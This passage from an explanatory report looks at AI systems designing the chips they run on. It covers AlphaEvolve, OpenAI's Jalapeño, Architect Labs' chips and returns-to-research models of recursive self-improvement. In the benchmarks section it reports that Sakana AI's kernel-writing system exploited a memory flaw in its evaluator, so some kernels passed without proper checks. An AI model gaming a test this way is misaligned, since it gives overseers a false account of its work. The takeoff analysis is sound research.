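Human engineers made all the changes in Dally's list. *Heeding Huang's Law* credits Nvidia's research group of more than 300 people with helping to deliver the thousandfold gain. They changed number formats, invented instructions and asked developers to retrain their networks.

The argument from wider search compares a general reasoner with a placement program, but no company leaves the design of a chip to a placement program. The fair comparison is between engineers with their tools and an AI system with the same tools. The past trend already includes the engineers' general reasoning, so generality by itself gives no reason to expect a break from that trend. To cause one, an AI system would have to do more general reasoning than engineers do, or do it faster or better.

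More reasoning could make a real difference by letting companies develop more designs. Designing a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years, according to a summary published with Dally's lecture. Even Nvidia can therefore develop only a few designs, and nobody seriously tries most combinations of model and chip. If AI systems made design work cheap enough, a company could develop 20 designs in detail and manufacture the best. Even if each design were no better than a human team's average, the best of 20 would usually be better than a single attempt.

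Faster reasoning speeds up work that is limited by thinking time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as human ones. They could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and as much thinking as fits between Socrates's birth and Turing's death in under 21 hours. He asks whether such minds would still need a year and a half to produce the next generation of computing hardware, as people did.

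They surely wouldn't need as long to think. But the blog Astral Codex Ten adds that at such speeds other inputs would limit the rate of progress. Some of the four or five years of Dally's work on skipping zeros, for example, must have gone into ideas that a faster thinker could have dismissed in an afternoon. The rest went into training networks and testing designs, and a faster thinker would still have to wait for many of those results.

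Better reasoning is harder to judge from the GPU record, because people did all the reasoning in it. One plausible advantage is breadth. At a chip company, the person who understands rounding errors may never talk to the person who understands memory circuits, so an idea that needs both may take years to appear. A single system that knew both subjects well could notice the connection at once. NUS School of Computing's *NUS hosts NVIDIA Chief Scientist William Dally for Distinguished Speakers Series* (2026) quotes Dally's opinion that hardware design "still requires substantial human creativity". We can't tell from the GPU record whether that will remain true, because it depends on what AI models can do.

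### One general mind or many pieces

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about the importance of generality in a 2008 debate, long before language models could write circuit code. Hanson argued that a mind's abilities come mostly from many pieces of knowledge and skill that accumulate slowly, and much less from a few deep insights into how minds work. He thought of AI as something like the Industrial Revolution. As Astral Codex Ten describes his view, inventors built on one another's work, from gears to steam engines to railways, and industrialisation didn't happen at any single moment.

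Dally's account of 4-bit numbers fits Hanson's view well, because making them work took more than a single insight. Engineers needed a good cut-off, a scale factor for each small group of numbers, and circuits that could use both, all of which they developed over several years. A newcomer with excellent general reasoning but none of this knowledge would have had to rediscover it. Adam Gleave made a similar point about AI as a whole in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, saying that progress had come from an accumulation of tricks and a lot of computing power.

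Gleave also thought that companies were already spending so much on specialised chips that the chips would soon be close to physical limits. This was too pessimistic, at least about peak speed. By Dally's figures, Nvidia's chips became 16 times as fast between the A100 of 2020 and the B200 of 2024, and shorter numbers again contributed much of the gain. Restating a problem often avoids the limits that applied to the earlier version.

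In 2019, Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model called Comprehensive AI Services, in which AI develops as a growing collection of systems that each perform a bounded task. Some of these tasks are part of AI research, so the collection can improve its systems and add new ones. In Drexler's model, it can eventually do everything a general reasoner could, without any single system having general abilities and goals of its own.

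To design a TPU, one service might propose number formats, another might train small networks to measure the loss of accuracy, and others might generate circuits and place them. Together, they could discover the 4-bit format even if none of them understood the whole design. Nvidia's MAGNet system already resembles one of these services. It generates AI chips from a template with adjustable settings, and engineers used it to compare ways of moving data through the chip. The resulting test chip performed 95.6 trillion operations per watt, against 9 trillion for the H100, though it was tiny and ran at low voltage with 4-bit numbers.

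MAGNet is still a specialised optimiser in the sense used here, but it searches a much larger space than a placement program does. Once people know that a feature matters, they can add it to the settings that a program searches. So a specialised program can, in principle, find almost any *particular* improvement that a general reasoner can, but somebody has to widen the problem first. Drexler's services would have to take over that step. A service could do this by looking for the part of the chip that wastes the most energy and starting a search there. But the more kinds of waste it could recognise and kinds of remedy it could propose, the more it would resemble a general reasoner.

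Gleave considered a version of this in which the complete collection of services is much stronger than half of it. He thought this somewhat more plausible than other stories of sudden progress but still unlikely, because people could usually do the work of the missing services, as chip engineers do now.

Yudkowsky replies that generality gives a mind something that a collection of narrow skills lacks. In a later exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, he compared humans with chimpanzees. To build the first nuclear plant, people had to master nuclear physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else, and evolution had not prepared them for each of these fields separately. The abilities that had helped their ancestors chip flint axes and outwit one another were general enough for all of them. Chimpanzees lack that generality, and no number of them could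 build the plant. On this view, Hanson's pieces matter, but a general mind can acquire them itself, and much faster than evolution could.

Christiano answered that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for making technology, so a small change could make a huge difference. AI companies, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should find such changes early, while the benefits are still small. Yudkowsky agreed that generality might develop differently when people deliberately aim for it, and described the AI systems of the time as broad but shallow. However, he did not accept that this made smooth progress the obvious expectation.

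The chimpanzee comparison is better evidence that generality is valuable than that AI systems differ from chip designers. Humans are the general reasoners in Yudkowsky's example, and humans already design the chips. Hanson's argument also has a weakness, because even if ability consists mainly of accumulated pieces, those pieces may spread much faster among AI systems than among people. A human engineer needs many years to learn the details of chip design and takes most of that knowledge away on leaving the company, whereas a language model that has learned the same details can run as thousands of copies.

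In practice, general systems also use specialised ones. Dally remarks that a "dumb" language model with a calculator is better at calculations than a smart one without. The same should hold for circuits. A general model that needed a layout would do best to run a program like Cadence's and use its own reasoning for other work. From the outside, the model and its tools would look much like one of Drexler's collections, with the model as the service that chooses the tasks.

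This also suggests that a general model could contribute most to the architecture, the number format and the match between model and chip, where human attention is scarce and one good decision can be worth several doublings. It would add little to the layout of a finished circuit, where existing programs already come close to human experts.

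## What have general-purpose models achieved in designing the hardware they run on?

Language models have improved circuits in the chips that run them, and in 2026 AI agents designed entire processors. (An agent is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a circuit simulator.) On AI chips, the gains that companies attribute to the models are mostly between 1% and 15%, and each applies to only part of a chip or part of the work it does. Companies have also announced gains of 1.5 to 4.6 times, but those are based on simulations and projections, or came more from human engineers than from the models.

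### How AlphaEvolve searches

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, which combines Google's Gemini language models with a program that scores their suggestions. Google DeepMind described the cycle in a 2025 paper:

1. An engineer supplies a working program and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a program that runs each new version and gives it a score.
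2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from a database and shows them to Gemini with their scores.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator tests the changed program, rejects it if it gives wrong answers, and otherwise scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions and returns to step 2. It keeps some variety as well as the top scorers, because a mediocre program may contain an idea that leads to a better one.

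The cycle resembles simulated annealing, which improves a layout by trying random changes. But nearly every random change to a computer program breaks it, so annealing would fail to improve code. Gemini has learned from a vast amount of code, so many more of its changes work.

An engineer only has to write a new evaluator to apply AlphaEvolve to a new kind of problem. Google has used AlphaEvolve on circuits, data centres and pure mathematics, whereas AlphaChip can only place blocks. AlphaEvolve is therefore general in the range of problems it can work on, but it has to take the evaluator as given, even if the evaluator measures the wrong thing.

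### What AlphaEvolve saved Google

The 2025 paper describes one change to a TPU. Google's engineers gave AlphaEvolve the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit and asked for a version that used less area and power. Although people had already optimised the circuit heavily, AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. The TPU designers checked it and put it into an upcoming chip.

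However, according to the paper, Google's logic synthesis software, which runs later in the design process, independently found the same saving. Finding it earlier may help the engineers, but the finished TPU would have been about as good without AlphaEvolve.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors are still half idle, which wastes their remaining capacity. The formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google preferred it to a neural network trained by reinforcement learning because the formula performed better and engineers could read and debug it.

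AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one heavy operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. It cuts each grid into tiles that fit into the chip's fast memory, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grid. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve found a better one in days instead of months. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and reduced Gemini's training time by about 1%.

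The 23% shrinks to 1% because the kernel accounts for only a small part of training. If a kernel takes up a fraction *f* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

fraction of total time saved = *f* × (1 − 1/*s*)

A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 81% as long, so 1 − 1/*s* is about 0.19. For the total saving to be 1%, the kernel's original share of training time, *f*, must be about 0.01/0.19, or roughly 5%. Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would therefore have shortened Gemini's training by only about 5%.

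Repeating the speed-up would also save less time each round. After the first, the kernel takes about 4.4% of the shorter total. Another 23% speed-up would save 0.8%, and a third would save even less. A tool that worked only on this kernel would soon have little left to gain, but engineers can move AlphaEvolve to the next bottleneck. They have already used it to speed up an attention kernel by 32%.

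A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had gone from pilot tests to regular use in optimising the next generation of TPUs. In two days it found better policies for deciding which data to drop when a small, fast memory fills up. Finding such policies had previously taken people months. The start-up Substrate used it to get a several-fold speedup in simulations of lithography, the process that prints circuits onto silicon.

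The remark about TPU brains and TPU bodies comes from the same account. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was describing a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the next TPUs. Dean did not give the savings in area or power, or say whether this was the circuit from the 2025 paper. An unusual-looking circuit is weak evidence of a better chip, given what the synthesis software did with the circuit in that paper.

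### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is an inference chip, meant for running finished models rather than training new ones. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its engineers had designed the chip with Broadcom, a chip company that turned the design into silicon. They went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and OpenAI's models sped up parts of the work.

*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026), written for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, puts the time from the first hiring to tape-out at about 16 months. Both figures can be right, since a team has to be hired before it can start designing. Either would be very fast for a chip of this kind. Nobody has built the same chip without the models, so we don't know how much of the speed came from them.

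The models' work on the circuits is easier to isolate. According to *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), OpenAI's engineers began using GPT-4o in early 2025 to rework the chip's adders, multipliers and other arithmetic circuits. These circuits were in the matrix unit, which multiplies grids of numbers, and the vector unit, which handles lists of them. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A new adder was also about 15% smaller and just as fast as the old one.

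OpenAI estimates that the changes together shrank the logic in the vector unit by about 13% and in the matrix unit by about 10%. The finished chip includes these changes, and OpenAI confirmed the improvements when it tested the silicon.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is far less capable than the models of late 2026. It still found savings in circuits that experts had worked on, which suggests that the number of attempts mattered more than the depth of the reasoning. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes the method similarly. In Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*, he says that engineers take parts people have already optimised and "just pour compute into it". By his account, human designers would have needed weeks to find the same changes.

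The whole chip performs very well. In OpenAI's tests of the physical chip on three large language models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as leading commercial systems at peak throughput, and it returned complete responses 1.7 to 3.6 times as fast (Business Standard, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*, points out that OpenAI ran the tests itself and compared Jalapeño with an Nvidia system that had already been superseded. But the tests used SemiAnalysis's public benchmark. Shan and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's laboratory, also found that Jalapeño beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test.

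The comparison should account for the chips' ages. The GB300 reached customers in 2025, and OpenAI planned to start deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026. Dally's figures for Nvidia imply that a chip one year newer should do about 1.8 times as much work per watt. Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times is remarkable for a company's first chip, but it is close to that existing trend.

The models' circuits can explain only a small part of the lead. Even if reducing the vector unit's area by 13% also reduced its power by 13%, and the unit used all the chip's power, Jalapeño would do only 1/0.87, or 1.15, times as much work per watt. The true contribution must be smaller, because memory and data movement also use a lot of power. Shan and colleagues credit the close fit between Jalapeño's hardware and software, and OpenAI also emphasises an architecture that moves less data. Jalapeño also benefits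 from a newer manufacturing process than Nvidia's GB300, which TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies as TSMC's 3-nanometre technology.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) describes how the company used earlier models to help design the chip and get the first samples working, and newer models to help program it. Work on a chip's performance can continue after it is manufactured because models can keep rewriting its kernels, even though its circuits are fixed until the next chip.

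Jalapeño closes only part of the feedback loop. It can run the models that helped design it, so using them to design the next chip may cost less. But Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and others to train new models.

OpenAI has since applied the same method to AMD's chips, which it also uses. *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, published in November 2026, describes how the models rewrote the code that defines the circuits in important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU. The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area. The gains were below 10% on blocks of AMD's next flagship CPU, the general-purpose processor that works alongside the GPUs. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture.

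OpenAI estimates that this work achieved in less than five months what would normally take about a year. This matters more for judging acceleration than the 14% does, because it suggests that design work on these blocks went more than twice as fast. But it is one company's estimate for selected blocks, and redesigning some blocks faster doesn't make the whole chip arrive twice as soon.

### Complete chips from a written specification

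Other groups have used AI to design a complete chip. *Researchers Build an AI for Chip Design*, from the electronics site Hackster, describes a processor that a system from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its partners designed in five hours. The researchers had it manufactured, and it ran about as fast as an Intel 486, a chip from around 1990.

Language models have since produced faster processors from much less information. TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* reports that an agent system called Design Conductor turned a 219-word specification into the full layout of a processor called VerCore in 12 hours. VerCore exists only in simulation, where it roughly matches a cheap Intel laptop processor from 2011, about 15 years earlier.

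Redwood is closer to the hardware that AI runs on. It is an AI accelerator for robots and drones, designed by an AI system from the start-up Architect Labs. Two human architects wrote the specification. According to Architect Labs, the AI system wrote all of the circuit code, tests, low-level software and kernels in less than two weeks. If the architects change the specification, the system can usually produce and check a new version within 48 hours.

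Redwood runs language models on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire after manufacture to try out a circuit. This is good evidence that the design works. But FPGAs are slow and use a lot of power, so Architect Labs had to estimate how Redwood would perform as an ordinary chip, which nobody has made. Compared with measurements of Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, it projects 1.75 times the speed at about half the power, or 3.4 times the performance per watt.

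Architect Labs assumed a similar manufacturing process for both chips, which removes one unfair advantage. But the Jetson Orin Nano went on sale in early 2023, about three and a half years before Redwood's announcement. If energy efficiency improved as fast as it has in Nvidia's data-centre chips, it would rise about eightfold in that time, or about sixfold without better manufacturing. Small chips for robots may well improve more slowly, but a projected 3.4-fold gain over a chip that old does not suggest that Redwood is ahead of the trend.

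Architect Labs calls this a recursive self-improvement loop. But a chip for drones is poorly suited to running a large team of chip-designing agents. The loop would close only if Redwood or a larger successor ran the AI system that designs the next version, and ran it better than existing chips do.

### Frostbite and the choice of an architecture

In November 2026 the same company announced Frostbite, a CPU. According to Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), the agents read research papers, compared possible architectures using simple Python models and chose one, rather than only following a specification. They wrote a 141-page plan but deleted it after producing the first version of the circuits, because many of its estimates turned out to be far off. They then repeatedly revised the instruction set, compiler, circuits and final layout together.

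The architecture is unusual. An ordinary processor receives a program as a list of instructions, any of which may read or change the same piece of memory. To run several at once, the processor must detect which ones depend on each other, which takes chip area and power.

Frostbite instead uses interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph. Each node has one main connection. When two nodes are joined by their main connections, the processor replaces the pair according to a fixed rule. These pairs can't overlap, so the processor can rewrite them in any order, or all at once, and get the same result. Each piece of data also has only one owner, so it can stay in a small memory next to the circuit that uses it.

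Architect Labs illustrates this with a program that searches for ways to place five queens on a five-by-five chessboard. As an interaction net, the program takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of rewrites that must happen one after another is only 262 steps. On average, about 12 rewrites can therefore happen at once, and the programmer doesn't have to divide up the work.

On 25 test programs, Frostbite averaged 4.59 times the performance per watt of a conventional processor core. The agents could use ten of those programs to tune the design. On the other 15, it averaged 3.83 times (Downing, 2026, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*). The two averages imply a ratio of about six on the ten tuning programs, so part of the advantage came from fitting the design to the test, but most of it carried over to new programs.

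The comparison has several other limits. Architect Labs has a complete layout but no physical chip, so the figures come from pre-manufacture tests. The conventional core runs its instructions in order, while the fastest modern processors rearrange them, so we learn little from the test about Frostbite's speed against the best CPUs. Some of the test programs were also 1/64 the size of the standard versions, which suits a chip with small local memories. Frostbite might lose some of its lead on full-size programs.

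Architect Labs says it designed Frostbite with "zero architectural priors", meaning that people did not suggest an architecture. But the agents didn't invent the central idea, interaction nets, which the computer scientist Yves Lafont proposed in 1990. Nexithon Technologies' *Tendrils Raised $30M to Redo the CPU* (2026) describes a four-person team in Cambridge that was already planning a processor based on them. The team's company, Tendrils, announced its funding eight days before Frostbite appeared, and Architect Labs recommends Tendrils' introduction to interaction nets.

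Much of human architects' work is still choosing neglected ideas and making them work. Dally's four-bit numbers, for example, relied on older ideas about rounding and scaling. If Frostbite performs as expected in silicon, it will be good evidence that AI agents can do this kind of work too. Although Frostbite is a CPU, it could also matter for AI, because agents spend much of their time running ordinary programs. According to Nexithon Technologies, these programs accounted for up to 90.6% of the delay in some tests.

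### Benchmarks and false successes

Researchers have also built standard tests for this work, which allow fairer comparisons than company announcements do. Early in 2025, Stanford researchers published KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks in which a model must write kernels for neural networks. The best models of the time matched the speed of PyTorch, a standard software library, in fewer than 20% of cases. Later that year, Nvidia researchers published CVDP, a set of 783 problems in circuit design and verification. With one attempt per problem, the best models solved at most 34% of those that involved writing circuit code.

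Those scores are now badly out of date. By November 2026, OpenAI was testing its GPT-6 Astra model on complete processor cores that use RISC-V, a free instruction set. In these tests, the model either improves an existing core or designs one from a specification. Progress in software has been similar, with Claude Mythos Preview having sped up Anthropic's training code roughly 52-fold.

A high score can also come from a mistake in the test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that wrote kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard ones. Outside programmers soon found that some of the results were false. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluator used memory, which let some kernels pass without a proper check of their answers. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem.

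Circuit design offers some protection against this, because programs can often prove that a rewritten circuit behaves exactly like the original. That may help explain why language models have had their clearest success in rewriting circuits. No program can prove that a new architecture will suit the neural networks of three years from now, so a model that proposes an architecture gets slower and less reliable feedback.

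### Who chose the problem?

The table compares what people decided in each project with what they left to the AI system. The last column is a judgement about whether a specialised optimiser could have produced the same result.

| Result | People decided | The AI system decided | Could a specialised optimiser do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU circuit, 2025 | The circuit's function and the score | How to write the circuit | Yes, and one did |
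| Gemini kernel | The kernel, the test cases and the score | The rule for tile sizes | Probably |
| Jalapeño and AMD circuits | The architecture and each block's function | The structure of the circuits | Partly |
| Redwood | The specification | Circuits, tests, low-level software and kernels | No |
| Frostbite | The test programs and the goal | Almost everything from the instruction set to the layout | No |

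The Jalapeño circuits are the hardest to classify. Specialised programs can design small adders too. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Nvidia's PrefixRL, a reinforcement learning program, designed a 64-bit adder 25% smaller than the one from standard software. That saving is larger than OpenAI's 15%, but OpenAI was designing a different and more complicated kind of adder.

The faster multiplier is better evidence of flexible reasoning. Synthesis software normally has to preserve what a circuit does on each tick of the clock, so it would not shorten a calculation from two ticks to one. A change like that also affects the circuits that wait for the answer. Engineers and their software had already worked on AMD's blocks for years, and the models still found improvements. But a human engineer could have made all these changes, and people chose which block to work on in every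 case.

No single specialised optimiser could have produced Redwood, because the work required reading a specification in ordinary language and then writing circuits, tests and software that fitted together. Redwood most clearly shows that a general model can replace a lot of engineering labour, since the two architects had already made the decisions that matter most for performance. Frostbite's agents made many of those decisions themselves, but TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) points out that people still decided what the chip should be good at by picking the test programs.

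The evidence for better performance is therefore weakest where the reasoning was most general. Frostbite's lead comes from tests of a chip that has not been made, while the circuits that OpenAI and Google have put into real chips came from searches within narrow limits. This may only reflect timing, because a new architecture takes longer to get into a real chip than a smaller multiplier does. None of these systems started from the request "improve yourself" and concluded that it needed a better chip, as the model in the TPU story did.

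A model that received such a request might sensibly leave the chip unchanged. Ricursive Intelligence, which two of AlphaChip's creators now run, wants to design chips and models together, and it has built a language model for its chip design platform. *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* describes a public version of that model but no chips. The company's researchers fitted the model to Nvidia's existing hardware. In tests on smaller models, they reached similar performance on code with up to 16 times less computation than their starting recipe needed by changing the model's structure, training method and data. No circuit that a language model has improved so far has saved nearly that much.

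## When does improving the improver speed progress up?

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, imagines that the engineers who design computer chips are software running on the chips they design. He uses this thought experiment to show how strongly feedback could change the pace of progress.

Suppose the engineers need 18 months of work to double the speed of their chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then run twice as fast, so they fit the next 18 months of work into 9 months on the calendar. The third doubling takes 4.5 months and the fourth 2.25. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds three years:

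18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Chip speed would therefore pass every finite level before month 36. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a similar calculation in 1985, in which the first doubling takes two years and the limit is four years.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to happen. The result depends on strong assumptions, most of which appear in his earlier version, *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). Faster chips must make the engineers think proportionally faster, and the chips must not reach physical limits. The rest of the economy must speed up too, so the customers and investors also run on the chips, and robots give the engineers equally fast hands and instruments. Otherwise the engineers would spend most of their time waiting for the factory. Finally, every doubling must take the same 18 months of work.

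Under those assumptions, even a serious obstacle causes little delay. If the engineers already ran 64 times as fast as people and got stuck for ten years of their own time, the rest of the world would wait about eight weeks.

Real chip engineers use computers but don't run on them. Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, sealed so nobody could copy the design. He guessed that the next doubling would take 17 months instead of 18. One reader objected that engineers depend on computers much more than that, because they could never simulate a modern chip on ten-year-old machines. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old machines together.

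He compared a single improvement to buying one bond. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a bond that pays $500 a year will then earn $100,500 every year. Their income keeps growing only if they reinvest the interest. The faster kernel that AlphaEvolve found for Gemini's training was a single gain of this kind.

### How much harder each doubling gets

The least realistic assumption about the research itself is that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so later doublings take more work. Eth and Davidson measure this effect with the returns to research, *r*, the number of times performance doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input means all the work ever put into the problem.

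Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling its performance doubles the amount of research it does each month, for instance because twice as many copies fit on the same chips. The pace of progress then follows from *r*:

1. If one doubling of cumulative research gives *r* doublings of performance, then one doubling of performance takes 1/*r* doublings of cumulative research. Cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
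2. Each doubling of performance therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
3. After each doubling, the AI works twice as fast.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2 times as long as the one before.

When *r* is exactly 1, the work and the speed both double, so every doubling takes equally long and growth is exponential. The doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1, and they get longer and progress slows if it is below 1. The table shows three rounds, with the first doubling taking 12 months and the work in the first round set to 1.

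| Round | Speed of research | Work if *r* = 0.7 | Months if *r* = 0.7 | Work if *r* = 1.3 | Months if *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 1.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 16.2 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 7.2 | 21.7 | 2.9 | 8.7 |

The first three rounds take fairly similar times, 50 months with an *r* of 0.7 and 31 months with an *r* of 1.3. But a thousandfold improvement, which is ten rounds, would take about 53 years in the first case and less than five and a half years in the second.

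Ideas get harder to find in both cases. With an *r* of 1.3, each doubling takes 70% more work than the last, but progress still accelerates. A sceptic therefore has to show that diminishing returns are steep enough to outweigh the growth in research, not just that they exist.

### When AI does only part of the research

The calculation above assumes that research speeds up in step with AI performance, which isn't true for most tools. Let *f* be the number of times the speed of research doubles when performance doubles. It is 1 for an AI that does all the research and close to 0 for a program that helps only a little. Each doubling of performance then takes 2^(1/*r* − *f*) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates by itself only if *r* × *f* is greater than 1.

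Yudkowsky illustrates the same kind of threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. Physicists use *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A burst of neutrons dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

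In the research model, *r* × *f* corresponds to *k*. A 1% gain in performance makes research *f*% faster, which eventually adds about another *r* × *f*% to performance. If *k* is 0.5, a 1% gain leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. Paul Christiano disputes how sharp this threshold would be in practice. The comparison with a reactor is not exact, because when *k* is above 1, a reactor's doubling time is constant, while the research model's shrinks.

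Yudkowsky's guess about Intel gives a rough value of *f* for ordinary design tools. With computers from ten years ahead, which would be about 100 times as fast, each doubling would take 17 months instead of 18. Research would be about 6% faster, so *f* is about 0.012. Even if *r* for chips is as high as 5, *k* is only 0.06. Feedback of that strength makes every gain about 6% larger and never produces acceleration. *k* would still be below 1 if the guess were ten times too low.

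So the model supports the main objection that feedback from specialised programs such as AlphaChip should leave the trend almost unchanged. But it gives no reason to expect the same from a system that does most of the research.

Carl Shulman points out in Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* that a fax machine that makes office workers 0.1% more productive also helps the people who design fax machines, but nobody expects an explosion from that. He thinks feedback becomes important when AI contributes about as much as the human researchers do, raising their productivity by 50% or 100%. AI can reach that point while still being worse than people at parts of the job. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* roughly estimates that automating half of the tasks in AI research is like doubling the staff, and automating 90% is like having ten times as many people.

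General reasoning therefore affects the feedback loop mostly through *f*. A general reasoner can take over a growing share of the work, so its improvements affect the speed of research more than improvements to a placement program, which can take over only one task however fast it runs.

### The record for chips

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a paper by the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, examines how much harder chips have become to improve. Shulman uses its data in the interview. Over the period it covers, the computing power a dollar buys rose a million-fold, while the research effort needed to keep up that pace rose 18-fold.

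Shulman draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the 18-fold rise in research effort, which people often cite as evidence that progress will run out. A million-fold gain in computing power is about 20 doublings, and an 18-fold rise in research effort is just over four, so each doubling of effort went with almost five doublings of computing power. If the chips had been running AI systems that could replace the researchers, the supply of research would have grown a million-fold while the need for it grew 18-fold.

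These figures also let us correct the thought experiment. An 18-fold rise over 20 doublings means that each doubling took about 16% more research than the last. If the engineers work twice as fast after each doubling but have 16% more research to do for the next, the first three doublings take 18, 10.4 and 6 months, and the whole series takes about 43 months instead of 36. The rising difficulty of chip research, at its historical rate, hardly changes the result.

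Patel quotes a second pair of growth rates from the same paper, 35% a year for transistor density and 7% a year for the number of researchers. These rates give an *r* of about 4.4. Shulman thinks *r* has fallen somewhat as transistors have become harder to shrink.

But over those decades the industry also bought more expensive instruments and test factories, which an AI system could not copy as easily as it copies itself. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) try to allow for this in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* They start with an *r* of about 5 and reduce it to 3, assuming that human thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. They then double it to 6, because better hardware lets developers train more capable models as well as run more copies. Finally, they lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements have gone, and make a further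 deduction because some experts believe current chip technology is close to its limits.

Each of these steps is a guess, and the doubling is a large one. Without it, the final figure would be about 2 before the deduction for physical limits. The historical record may also no longer apply. Shrinking transistors drove much of the past gain, but by Dally's figures better manufacturing contributed only 13% of the doublings in Nvidia's recent AI chips. Nobody has measured *r* separately for the kinds of improvement that now matter most, such as shorter numbers. Still, the estimate for chips would have to be several times too high for the true value to be below 1. Davidson and colleagues estimate about a 65% chance that better chip technology could sustain acceleration by itself if people did nothing to slow it.

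### The estimates for software

Estimates of *r* for software are much closer to the threshold. The research group Epoch AI estimated *r* by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Its central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields, which Eth and Davidson consider less relevant to leading AI systems, are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of planning within fixed limits), 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

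These numbers depend on poor measures of both research and progress. For computer vision, Epoch AI counted the people who had published papers on both vision and deep learning. This gives a student with one paper the same weight as a researcher with a career of important work, and it misses researchers at companies that don't publish. Epoch AI measured progress by the computing power needed to train a system to a fixed standard. But the feedback loop in the model depends on how efficiently a finished system runs, which may improve at a different rate. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also finds that the estimates for vision, reinforcement learning and language models rest on weak data and fall on both sides of 1.

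A more basic difficulty is that researchers had more computing power every year, which let them run larger experiments and try algorithms that nobody could have tested before. Some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the hardware. In a pure software loop, the chips stay the same, so researchers would lose that help and *r* would be lower.

Eth and Davidson give several reasons why the loss might be bearable. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can sometimes replace large ones. AI researchers could also plan experiments more carefully and stop them once the answer is clear. After allowing for limited hardware, Eth and Davidson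 settle on a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.

Values within that range lead to very different futures. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With an *r* of 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so the third ends after seven months and the fourth after 15. With an *r* of 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into three and a half months. A separate estimate of *r* by Davidson and a colleague, Thomas Houlden, includes gains in what AI systems can do as well as in efficiency. Their estimate is 1.2, with an even wider range of 0.4 to 3.6.

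Progress could still be fast with an *r* below 1. With an *r* of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Progress would be slowing the whole time, but it would start out very fast. Eth and Davidson compare this 30-fold gain to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems when they wrote, to which better chips and larger budgets also contributed.

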